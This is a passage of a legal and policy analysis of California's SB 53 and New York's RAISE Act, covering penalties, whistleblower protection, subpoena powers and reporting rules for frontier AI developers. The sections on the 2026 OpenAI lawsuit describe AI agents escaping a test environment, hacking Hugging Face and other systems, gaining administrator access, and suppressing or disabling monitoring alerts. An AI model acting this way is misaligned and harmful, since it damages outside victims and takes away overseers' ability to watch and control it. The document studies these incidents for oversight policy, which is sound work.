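This is a good reason to keep the assessments from the public, but a weaker reason to keep the full text from the state. The best argument for giving the state only a summary is that the Office could be hacked, and a thief would learn much less from a summary than from a full assessment. The trade groups raised the danger of hacking in September, when they also called quarterly reporting unnecessary. Legislators could have reduced the risk by leaving the assessments with the company and letting officials read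 them there.

Keeping a summary confidential also hides it from the readers most likely to catch a mistake, the company's own employees. If a company published its claims about an internal model, thousands of employees could compare them with what they saw at work, whereas only the few people who prepare a confidential summary are likely to know what it contains.

The change in penalties is more complicated than the reduction in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million that the committee described. The July amendments set out four combinations of knowledge and danger (a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe).

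| Violation by a developer | Maximum in the July amendments | Maximum in the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no danger | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing, no danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing, with danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with danger | $1 million, then $10 million for later violations | $1 million |

The $10 million figure applied only to a developer that had already knowingly endangered people and did so again. For a deliberate lie that put nobody in danger, the final maximum is $1 million, ten times the July maximum. A court must set the amount according to severity, so it might never impose the full $1 million for such a lie. Even so, the final law lets the Attorney General seek a larger penalty for a first false summary than the July amendments did, unless the lie caused danger, in which case the maximum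 is the same.

Legislators added the good-faith exception after the trade groups asked them to limit the ban to intentional falsehoods, or at least to intentional and reckless ones. The exception is narrower than the groups wanted, because a careless company can still break the law. Legislators also rejected a request to give companies 60 days to correct any violation before a penalty. The groups still complained in September that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error.

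Critics thought the industry had won too many concessions. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025), in the San Francisco Public Press, reported that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by technology companies. In January 2026, Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rated the law "vague" on safety, accountability and governance and "partial" on security and transparency. It objected that California had spread the work among existing offices instead of creating a dedicated regulator. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law also lacks any emergency response. SB 53 gives officials no legal authority to act quickly if a report reveals an imminent catastrophe.

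These criticisms describe the text accurately, but SB 1047 had a regulator, audits and larger penalties, and Newsom vetoed it. Stanford Law School describes SB 53 as what California's political process would accept. Anthropic supported the bill on the grounds that competition might otherwise tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A law that holds companies to their published promises can help prevent this even if nobody audits them. Political constraints are a less persuasive defence of the smaller omissions, such as the Office's lack of power to request an assessment it already knows about. That power would have placed little burden on developers and made the summaries much more useful.

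### Employees in place of inspectors

SB 53 gives officials no right to enter a developer's offices or question its staff, so the state depends on employee whistleblowers, who can quickly reveal omissions that an inspector might take weeks to find.

The whistleblower rules apply to frontier developers of any size. They protect a "covered employee" who reports information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline.

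Employees who qualify have strong legal protection. An employee who sues over a dismissal must show that the disclosure contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that relief. In deciding whether to grant it, the court considers whether the dismissal would deter colleagues from speaking up.

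Large developers must also run an internal channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously. They must give an employee who files a report monthly updates, and must share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Sharing the reports this way could later help the Attorney General, because a company would struggle to show that it made a statement to the state in good faith if its directors had received a warning that contradicted it.

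The main weakness is that the definition of a covered employee includes only those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly covers someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not an engineer who uses an internal model to write code and sees it switch off a monitoring tool.

That engineer would have to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. It protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law. SB 53 made this protection more useful by legally requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. The frameworks are public, so any employee can read their company's, notice that it has skipped a promised test, and report a violation.

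The general law helps less if the company has lied in a confidential summary, because the engineer probably hasn't seen the summary. It may not help at all if the model seems dangerous but the company has broken no rule. *The California Report* had suggested considering broader protection because a company can take serious risks without violating any existing law.

The July bill would have protected many more people, including contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members who worked on catastrophic risk. It would also have banned contracts that stopped outside safety firms from going to the authorities. According to the committee's July analysis, trade groups objected that calling contractors employees could cause confusion over who counts as an employee, and suggested the term "covered person" for both. Legislators instead removed contractors, and the committee noted in September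 that outside red-teamers and auditors would have no protection. They often know whether a company restricted an outside test so tightly that it could not fail.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for whistleblower protection. "Illusion" is too strong, because the staff who run safety tests usually have the most to report, and the law protects them well. But the narrow definition is a serious problem for developers' internal use of their models, where the first signs of trouble may appear during ordinary engineering work.

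The new rules also leave the Office of Emergency Services off the list of those a covered employee can safely tell. An employee who reported a legal violation to the Office would still have some protection, because the general law covers such reports to government agencies. But most tips will probably go to the Attorney General, while the summaries go to the Office, so someone has to compare the two to discover that a summary is false.

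### The first year, and the Carnegie report's advice

California has set up the reporting channel that the law requires. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, which the public can also use to report incidents. The Center is Cal OES's cybersecurity unit, so it is a sensible place to keep documents that hackers may target. Its page quotes the internal-use clause but has no guidance on what a good summary should contain.

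Official information about the first year is due from 1 January 2027, when the Office must start reporting each year on the incidents it has reviewed and the Attorney General must start reporting on disclosures by covered employees. Both must combine the information and remove names. Because there are only a handful of large frontier developers, officials may find it hard to describe an incident usefully without revealing whose model was involved.

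The most detailed advice on implementing the law is in *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) that the Carnegie Endowment published in November. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and write that its approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. That description is generous, because the statute gives no office an express power to verify them. They also call the law a first step and argue that California must do more to make verification work.

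The report recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", the people and organisations able to test models and judge companies' safety claims. It also recommends that the state ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Such automation would happen largely inside the companies, perhaps with models that nobody outside had used, so the internal-use summaries could be the state's main source of information about it. The report also treats the level of detail in companies' frameworks as an early choice that will shape the system for years. Detail matters for checking because a vague promise gives officials little to compare a summary with.

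Better evaluators would help only if they had access to the models and records. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but not to give access to evaluators the state chooses. The state also has to compete for experts. Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie report at Oxford, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the Office has at least one person who knows the law's weak points well. Two other contributors have joined companies that the Office will be reading about. Cuéllar went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, went to OpenAI.

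The Office could make the summaries more useful without new legislation. It could publish a template for companies to state which model they assessed, what tools the model had, how many trials they ran and what went wrong. It could also send follow-up questions when an answer lacked detail. Companies that wanted a good relationship with the state would probably cooperate, and a refusal might give the Attorney General a reason to look more closely. The Legislature would have to amend the law to make the answers compulsory.

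## The subpoenas of 2026 and the first test of California's law

In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its AI agents had carried out on another company. According to the state, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, about three times the number it had disclosed publicly. SB 53 seems to have played little part in the investigation through which Bonta's office got that figure.

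### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. Agents running on those models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the incident involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' other data and models.

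OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days afterwards. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had also ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping and misusing other people's resources. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so poor monitoring delays the deadline, as it does under the EU Code.

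OpenAI and outsiders have since identified similar attacks, including some on foreign government databases that hold health information. In another case, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, an attack with no outside victim who could report it.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

In September, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the Hugging Face attack below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law has four definitions of a critical safety incident, and the attack clearly falls outside three of them.

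| SB 53's definition | What happened | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, causing death or injury | No known injury, and no public evidence that anyone took a frontier model's weights | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The law lists autonomous cyberattacks, but the known damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
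| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they deceived OpenAI | Arguable |

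The fourth definition doesn't require any injury. The main difficulty is the word "deceives". An agent that disguises what it is doing has probably deceived someone, but one that goes through a gap in a security barrier may not have. OpenAI could also object that the agents were taking a test, but the law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and this one measured hacking. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company for days before their developer noticed, which seems good evidence that the catastrophic risk was greater than anyone had assumed.

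The state's reading is therefore defensible, but other readings are possible. The developer is also the first to apply the definition. If it decides that an incident doesn't qualify, it sends nothing, and officials may never learn that it made that decision.

A later discovery fits the fourth definition better. Boone, citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this during ordinary work, the exception for tests would not apply. OpenAI would have had to report the behaviour if it was deceptive and showed materially greater catastrophic risk. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

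Senator Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. That bill would have required developers to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. This wording fits the Hugging Face attack much better than SB 53's because it requires neither deception nor injury.

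In this case, though, a report would have added little to what OpenAI and Hugging Face soon published. A broader definition would have been more useful for the incidents that the public didn't hear about. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control. If the two counts used the same criteria, it disclosed more than 50 others only to investigators. Some may have been trivial, but under SB 53 the company could decide that without telling anyone.

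### From investigation to lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he was also watching whether the industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. Bonta had some leverage over OpenAI that he lacked over its competitors, because OpenAI had signed a binding agreement when his office cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement's security commitments included an internal committee to review each model's safety.

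Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes it as a demand for more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. The announcement from the California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), refers to "incidents" in the plural, so the investigation had already grown beyond Hugging Face.

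Bonta sued 47 days later. In his complaint, he accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, OpenAI gave investigators the number of incidents but withheld most of what they would need to check that number.

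OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and would keep engaging constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all confirmed that their models broke into outside systems during tests, which supports his point about other companies but doesn't explain the difference between 80 incidents and 27. That difference may have an innocent explanation, such as a different way of counting or incidents found after the public disclosures. No court has yet ruled on the complaint's allegations.

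The complaint's title page cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and California's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million, but under the older law courts can count a separate violation for each customer a company misled. It would take 400 violations to reach $1 million, and OpenAI has over a billion users.

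The older laws have other advantages for the state. SB 53 provides only for penalties, whereas Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. He also doesn't have to show that OpenAI's safety claims concerned catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, or overcome SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

SB 53 could still become relevant to the case, because violating it can also count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If any of those policies are in OpenAI's published frontier AI framework, breaking them would violate SB 53.

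The lawsuit gives the state another way to check what OpenAI has reported. Both sides in a California civil case can demand documents, question witnesses under oath and ask the judge to punish a party that withholds evidence. Through this process, called discovery, the state's lawyers can ask for the log of each incident and question the engineers who were on duty, though it often takes a year or more.

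### Where the subpoena power comes from

California's Attorney General normally issues investigative subpoenas under section 11180 of the Government Code and the sections that follow it. Section 11180 lets the head of a state department investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction, which for the Attorney General's Department of Justice include consumer-protection law and SB 53. Section 11181 lets the department inspect and copy records, send written questions, and issue subpoenas for documents, physical objects and testimony. The department can also put witnesses under oath. SB 53 has no criminal penalties of its own, but anyone who lies under oath to cover up a false report could be prosecuted for perjury.

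The Attorney General can subpoena a company without evidence that it has broken the law. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that a subpoena is valid if the department issuing it has authority to make the inquiry, the demand isn't too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The court compared this power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion that someone is breaking the law, or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is.

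On paper, Bonta could subpoena the full risk assessment behind every internal-use summary that a developer has sent to the Office of Emergency Services and compare the two, even without any sign that a summary was false. This would be a much stronger check than anything in SB 53. There is no public evidence that he has tried it, although companies and officials can keep a subpoena secret.

The power covers only evidence that a company already has, so it may not let officials run their own tests on a model. It also depends on the company having kept the evidence. Destroying records to keep them from an investigation is a crime, but a company may have deleted its raw test logs long before anyone asked for them.

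A company can also resist a subpoena by objecting that it is too broad, that the records are irrelevant, or that they include confidential communications with its lawyers. The last objection could apply to a lot of material, because companies often have lawyers direct the review of a serious incident. Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse, since section 11183 generally makes it a misdemeanour for an investigator to reveal what the company's private records contain.

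If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, the Attorney General has to ask a superior court to order it to. The company can argue its objections there and then appeal. It usually faces no penalty for ignoring the subpoena until it disobeys the court's order, which is contempt. A company can therefore gain months by sending an incomplete answer and waiting for the state to go to court. Bonta seems to have chosen to sue OpenAI over its conduct instead of going to court separately over the subpoena.

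The Attorney General mostly needs a practical reason to start investigating. Someone in the office has to decide that one company's records deserve months of work, and know enough to ask for the right ones. Hugging Face supplied the reason in this case. If a company's agents attacked only its own systems, or its staff wrote a misleading summary of an internal test, there might be no victim to complain. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, so the Attorney General may never see them.

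Careful drafting can partly make up for not knowing what to ask. Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI, announced on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), came five weeks before California's. The subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) defines the "July 2026 Intrusion" to include any incident that month in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to any computer, account or database. An answer covering only Hugging Face would therefore leave part of the demand unanswered. Alabama has no equivalent of SB 53 and issued the subpoena under its general powers, so California's law did not enable its Attorney General to demand evidence sooner than Alabama's.

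Expertise also matters, and The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that Bonta's office is adding in-house experts through an AI oversight programme. If that programme had access to the internal-use summaries, its staff could look for claims worth checking without waiting for an accident.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has been seeking some of the same information. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had confirmed subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people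 at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

The FTC relies on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. If a company falsely tells customers that it tests its models in secure environments under constant monitoring, the FTC has a fairly conventional case. A false statement in a confidential summary to California is much harder to fit under section 5, because no consumer sees it.

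The FTC could still discover by accident that a company lied to California. Its demands can cover internal documents and sworn testimony, and an engineer's account of an incident might contradict what the company told the state. The company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow a demand, and the FTC must go to federal court to enforce one. But the federal false-statements law applies to what companies tell the FTC, so a deliberate lie to the agency could bring a prison sentence, as it could have under the 2023 executive order.

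Section 5 is weaker on punishment, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation. It can order the company to stop, and seek penalties if the company disobeys. These orders often last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments, as the agency has demanded of companies that mishandled personal data. Such an order against a frontier developer could amount to an independent audit, but only after the FTC had won or settled a case.

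Section 6(b) of the same Act also gives the FTC a power that would suit routine checking, though California's investigation did not need it. The FTC can require companies to answer questions for a general study without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies, including OpenAI, about chatbots that act as companions. It could send every frontier developer the same questions about internal use, much as the European Commission can under Article 91. No law requires it to do so, and its priorities change with its leadership.

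### Complaints from outside groups

In February 2026, well before the Hugging Face attack, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own published framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI was treating the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

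OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do so. There is no public sign that Bonta acted on the allegation, and SB 53 doesn't require him to respond to such allegations.

The Midas Project could build a serious case from public documents because it and OpenAI agreed on most of the facts. OpenAI had published both its promise and its account of what it did, so they mainly disputed what the promise meant, which a judge could settle by reading the framework. SB 53's good-faith exception wouldn't directly help OpenAI, because the group alleged a broken promise, not a false statement.

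The group could not check OpenAI's claim about autonomy, which rested on the company's own evaluations, because it had no way to examine the logs or question the people who ran the tests. Both sides might have been right, the group about the wording and OpenAI about the model, or both might have been wrong. Public documents can show that a company broke a clear promise or failed to mention a test it had promised, but not that it invented a result. They also don't help outsiders check a confidential summary. The dispute gives developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

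On 12 November, four days before Bonta's suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) named Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. Public Citizen and two other groups joined the suit. The plaintiffs want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their complaint relies heavily on press reports of incidents, such as an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false tip that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police. Journalists could report these incidents because they affected someone outside the company.

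A court seems unlikely to freeze the work of five companies. But if the case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the groups could use discovery to demand internal records that SB 53 doesn't let them see. They must first show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, as the Unfair Competition Law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission. The companies will presumably argue that these groups were campaigning about AI anyway.

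## New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 gave New York's Attorney General access to a developer's safety rules with almost no redactions. It also required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. An amendment three months later removed both provisions. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much closer to California's SB 53, but it creates an office that can write rules and pass developers' confidential summaries to the Attorney General.

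### The bill that passed in June 2025

The original bill, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. Revenue did not matter, so a start-up that met both conditions with a single model and had no customers would have had the same duties as Google.

Before deploying a model, a company had to write a safety and security protocol describing in detail how it would test for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing a crime without meaningful human intervention. The company had to publish the protocol and send a copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency-services division. It could redact trade secrets from that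 copy, but if officials asked for the full text, it could withhold only what federal law required it to withhold.

An unredacted protocol shows only what a company promised to test. The bill separately required the company to record its tests and their results "as and when reasonably possible", in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to keep the records for as long as it deployed the model plus five years. The bill did not expressly require the company to hand these records over, and legislators had already dropped a requirement for independent audits. The Attorney General would probably have needed a subpoena to obtain the records, but could at least have expected them to exist.

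The bill also treated a company's own use of a model as deployment, with exceptions for developing or evaluating that model and for evaluating other frontier models. A coding model that only staff could use would therefore have needed a protocol and test records. The exceptions did not include using one model to develop another, so on a plain reading automated AI research counted as deployment. But the bill required no regular reports on internal use.

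Companies had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The original definition included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of the company's controls. Such an event counted even if nobody was hurt, provided it gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would very probably have met this definition. California considered the same attack below SB 53's reporting threshold, and New York's final law copies SB 53's definitions.

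### What the amendment removed

The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original text and replaced it. The original was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March. Going by those dates, the tougher original was in effect for about eight days, though there is no sign that anyone used it.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final law |
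|---|---|---|
| Official access to unredacted safety rules | On request | No express right |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No express duty to keep them |
| Internal use | Mostly counts as deployment | Framework must cover it, and companies send summaries |
| Incident reports go to | Attorney General and emergency-services division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
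| False statements | Banned if the company knows they are false or misleading | Banned unless reasonable and in good faith |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Yes | None under this law |

Hochul wanted the bill changed for two main reasons. In her signing memorandum, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She also wanted New York's law to build on California's and create a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*.

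The first reason is a fair criticism of some of the removed provisions. The original version banned companies from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm and required "appropriate safeguards", and a company might have had to wait for a court to learn what either phrase meant. But the criticism does not fit the access clause, which specified the document, the officials who could ask for it and the permitted redactions.

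Matching California explains more, because SB 53 has no access clause and no duty to keep test records. It may also have helped politically, because the White House's complaint about a "patchwork" of conflicting state laws is weaker against two large states with nearly the same law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that President Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the bill. But the law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls some provisions a marked departure from SB 53, so Hochul and the legislators could presumably have kept a clause about access if they had wanted to.

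The amendment improved the law in places. It extended the ban on knowing falsehoods to careless ones. It also introduced the internal-use summaries, from which officials would learn about a model's risks at regular intervals and not only after something went wrong.

New York's reduced penalties for repeated false statements are still higher than California's. Four false quarterly summaries could cost a company $10 million in New York ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others), compared with $4 million in California and $100 million at the rates in the June bill. These totals assume that a court would treat each summary as a separate violation, and the last three as "subsequent" before any ruling on the first, but the law doesn't settle either point.

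### Where New York differs from California

The new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) reported that Hochul had announced plans early in 2026 for an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which now fills that role. DIGIT receives incident reports and internal-use summaries, but only the Attorney General can sue over false or missing ones, and only large developers can be sued.

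California divides the work in much the same way, but SB 53 doesn't expressly let the Office of Emergency Services share a summary with the Attorney General. New York's law expressly lets DIGIT send summaries and incident reports to other government bodies, and requires it to consider sending them to the Attorney General "as appropriate". DIGIT could meet that requirement without sending any, but an official who finds a summary suspicious doesn't need a legal opinion before sending it to the Attorney General, who can investigate.

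DIGIT could also consult federal experts or other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using a secure platform that financial regulators already have. If New York and California compared summaries, they would notice if a company had told them different things. Most companies will presumably send both states the same document. Comparing summaries would then reveal little, but more specialists would have read the document.

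A developer that wants to send summaries less often than every three months needs DIGIT's agreement, whereas in California it can choose any reasonable schedule and notify the state. DIGIT could use this to bargain, for instance by accepting a summary every six months if the developer agreed to describe its tests properly.

The law also requires a frontier AI framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A company that publishes a vague framework has arguably violated this requirement, and the Attorney General could sue without proving that anything in the framework was false. The law doesn't define "in detail", but DIGIT could do so by regulation, which would be one of the safer uses of its rulemaking power.

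Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A company therefore can't extend the deadline by delaying its own determination. But after three days the company might not know much about the incident, and, as in California, it "may" update the report but doesn't have to.

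New York's law is narrower in its coverage of internal use because it applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State. "Deploy" now means making a model available to outsiders. A model that engineers build and use only in San Francisco would fall outside the law. If staff in a New York City office also used the model, the law would presumably apply, because the company would be operating it partly in the state.

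The confidentiality rules also seem to contain a mistake. The exemption from New York's public-records law covers internal-use reports "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably disregard the mistake, and the records law has its own exception for trade secrets.

### The disclosure statement

A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with DIGIT to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's names, its main address, its New York offices and three levels of contact person. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company need only list owners of 50% or more. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes materially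 out of date.

DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file the statement or leaves false information in it uncorrected. The office must first give notice and hold a hearing, but it doesn't have to go to court or show that the company lied. Over a full year, the fine would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

This daily fine applies only to the disclosure statement. DIGIT could fine a company for giving a false address in that statement, but not for falsely claiming in an internal-use summary that a dangerous model had passed its tests, however long the claim stood. For that, DIGIT would have to persuade the Attorney General to sue.

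Ownership information could help officials work out which companies are affiliates, and so whether a developer counts as large, but it won't show whether a test result is real. The statement might become more useful if DIGIT asked for more. The law lists what the statement must contain but also says it shall contain "all the information required by the office". On that wording, DIGIT could ask for a list of every frontier model that a company operates in New York, including unreleased ones, and a company that left one out would face the daily fine. A developer could reply that the Legislature meant the list to be complete, though the quoted words would then add very little.

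Large developers also pay for the office through fees divided among them, for which the law says they are "assessed". GRC Report writes that the office will be responsible for "assessing" large developers, but the final text requires it to assess their share of the office's costs, not the safety of their models.

### Whether the office can demand the evidence

Section 1429 lets DIGIT adopt rules to implement the law. The office also "may consider" further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The section's examples are providing information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office.

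The last example could restore much of the access that the amendment removed. The final law lets companies redact a framework when they publish it, but has no provision for redacting a copy sent to the state. DIGIT could therefore require the unredacted text, under a power that section 1429 expressly mentions. It could also require a full follow-up report after an incident, with logs attached, to make up for a brief first report.

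It is less clear whether DIGIT could demand the full assessment behind each internal-use summary, or the test logs behind that assessment. The open-ended list of examples and the fact that a report can have attachments suggest that it could. But the Legislature asked for "a summary", and it repealed a text that had required detailed test records. A developer would also point out that "may consider" is weaker than "may impose", although a power to consider requirements and never impose them would serve little purpose.

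In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court held that a health council had overstepped its authority by restricting indoor smoking after legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on the issue. Developers would say that an ambitious DIGIT rule also made a choice that belonged to the Legislature. DIGIT would have a better answer than the council did, because section 1429 specifically contemplates new reporting duties. A rule requiring full assessments might well survive, but one letting officials enter offices or question engineers probably wouldn't, because that isn't reporting.

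If a company ignored a valid reporting rule, the Attorney General could argue that the company had failed to transmit a document "required" under the Act and seek the usual penalties.

The Department of Financial Services has much stronger powers over banks and insurers. Its examiners can inspect their books and question their officers under oath. The law firm Alston & Bird writes that the Department now has direct regulatory authority over large AI developers, including those outside finance. That authority covers the duties in the RAISE Act, but it does not necessarily let the Department examine a developer as it would a bank. The examination powers come from New York's banking and insurance laws and apply to the businesses those laws regulate. The RAISE Act is in the General Business Law, and filing a disclosure statement does not bring a developer under the banking or insurance laws.

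The scope of the Department's subpoena power is less clear. New York law lets it issue subpoenas in investigations and hearings it has authority to conduct, and the RAISE Act authorises hearings only about disclosure statements and unpaid fees. A subpoena for ownership records would therefore be fairly easy to defend. A subpoena for the test logs behind an internal-use summary would be harder to defend, because the Legislature left enforcement of the risk reports to the Attorney General. No court seems to have considered the point, and a cautious department might prefer not to raise it.

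DIGIT can avoid the problem by sending the summary to the Attorney General, who can subpoena documents and testimony under section 63(12) of the Executive Law when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. That section also allows court orders to stop the conduct, so the Attorney General may be able to use this older law to obtain the remedy that the amendment deleted.

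Unlike California's courts, New York's courts expect some basis for such an inquiry, as the state's highest court explained in *Myerson v. Lentini Brothers* (1973). A New York investigator might therefore need a reason to doubt a summary before demanding the documents behind it. The standard is low, and a note from an expert at DIGIT explaining why a result looked implausible might meet it.

An employee could also give the authorities a reason to investigate. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, but section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees, and many contractors, who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. To be protected, an engineer who reported seeing an internal model switch off its monitoring would not have to know of any rule the company had broken. Nor would the engineer have to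 belong to the safety team, as SB 53's protection requires.

### Preparations before January 2027

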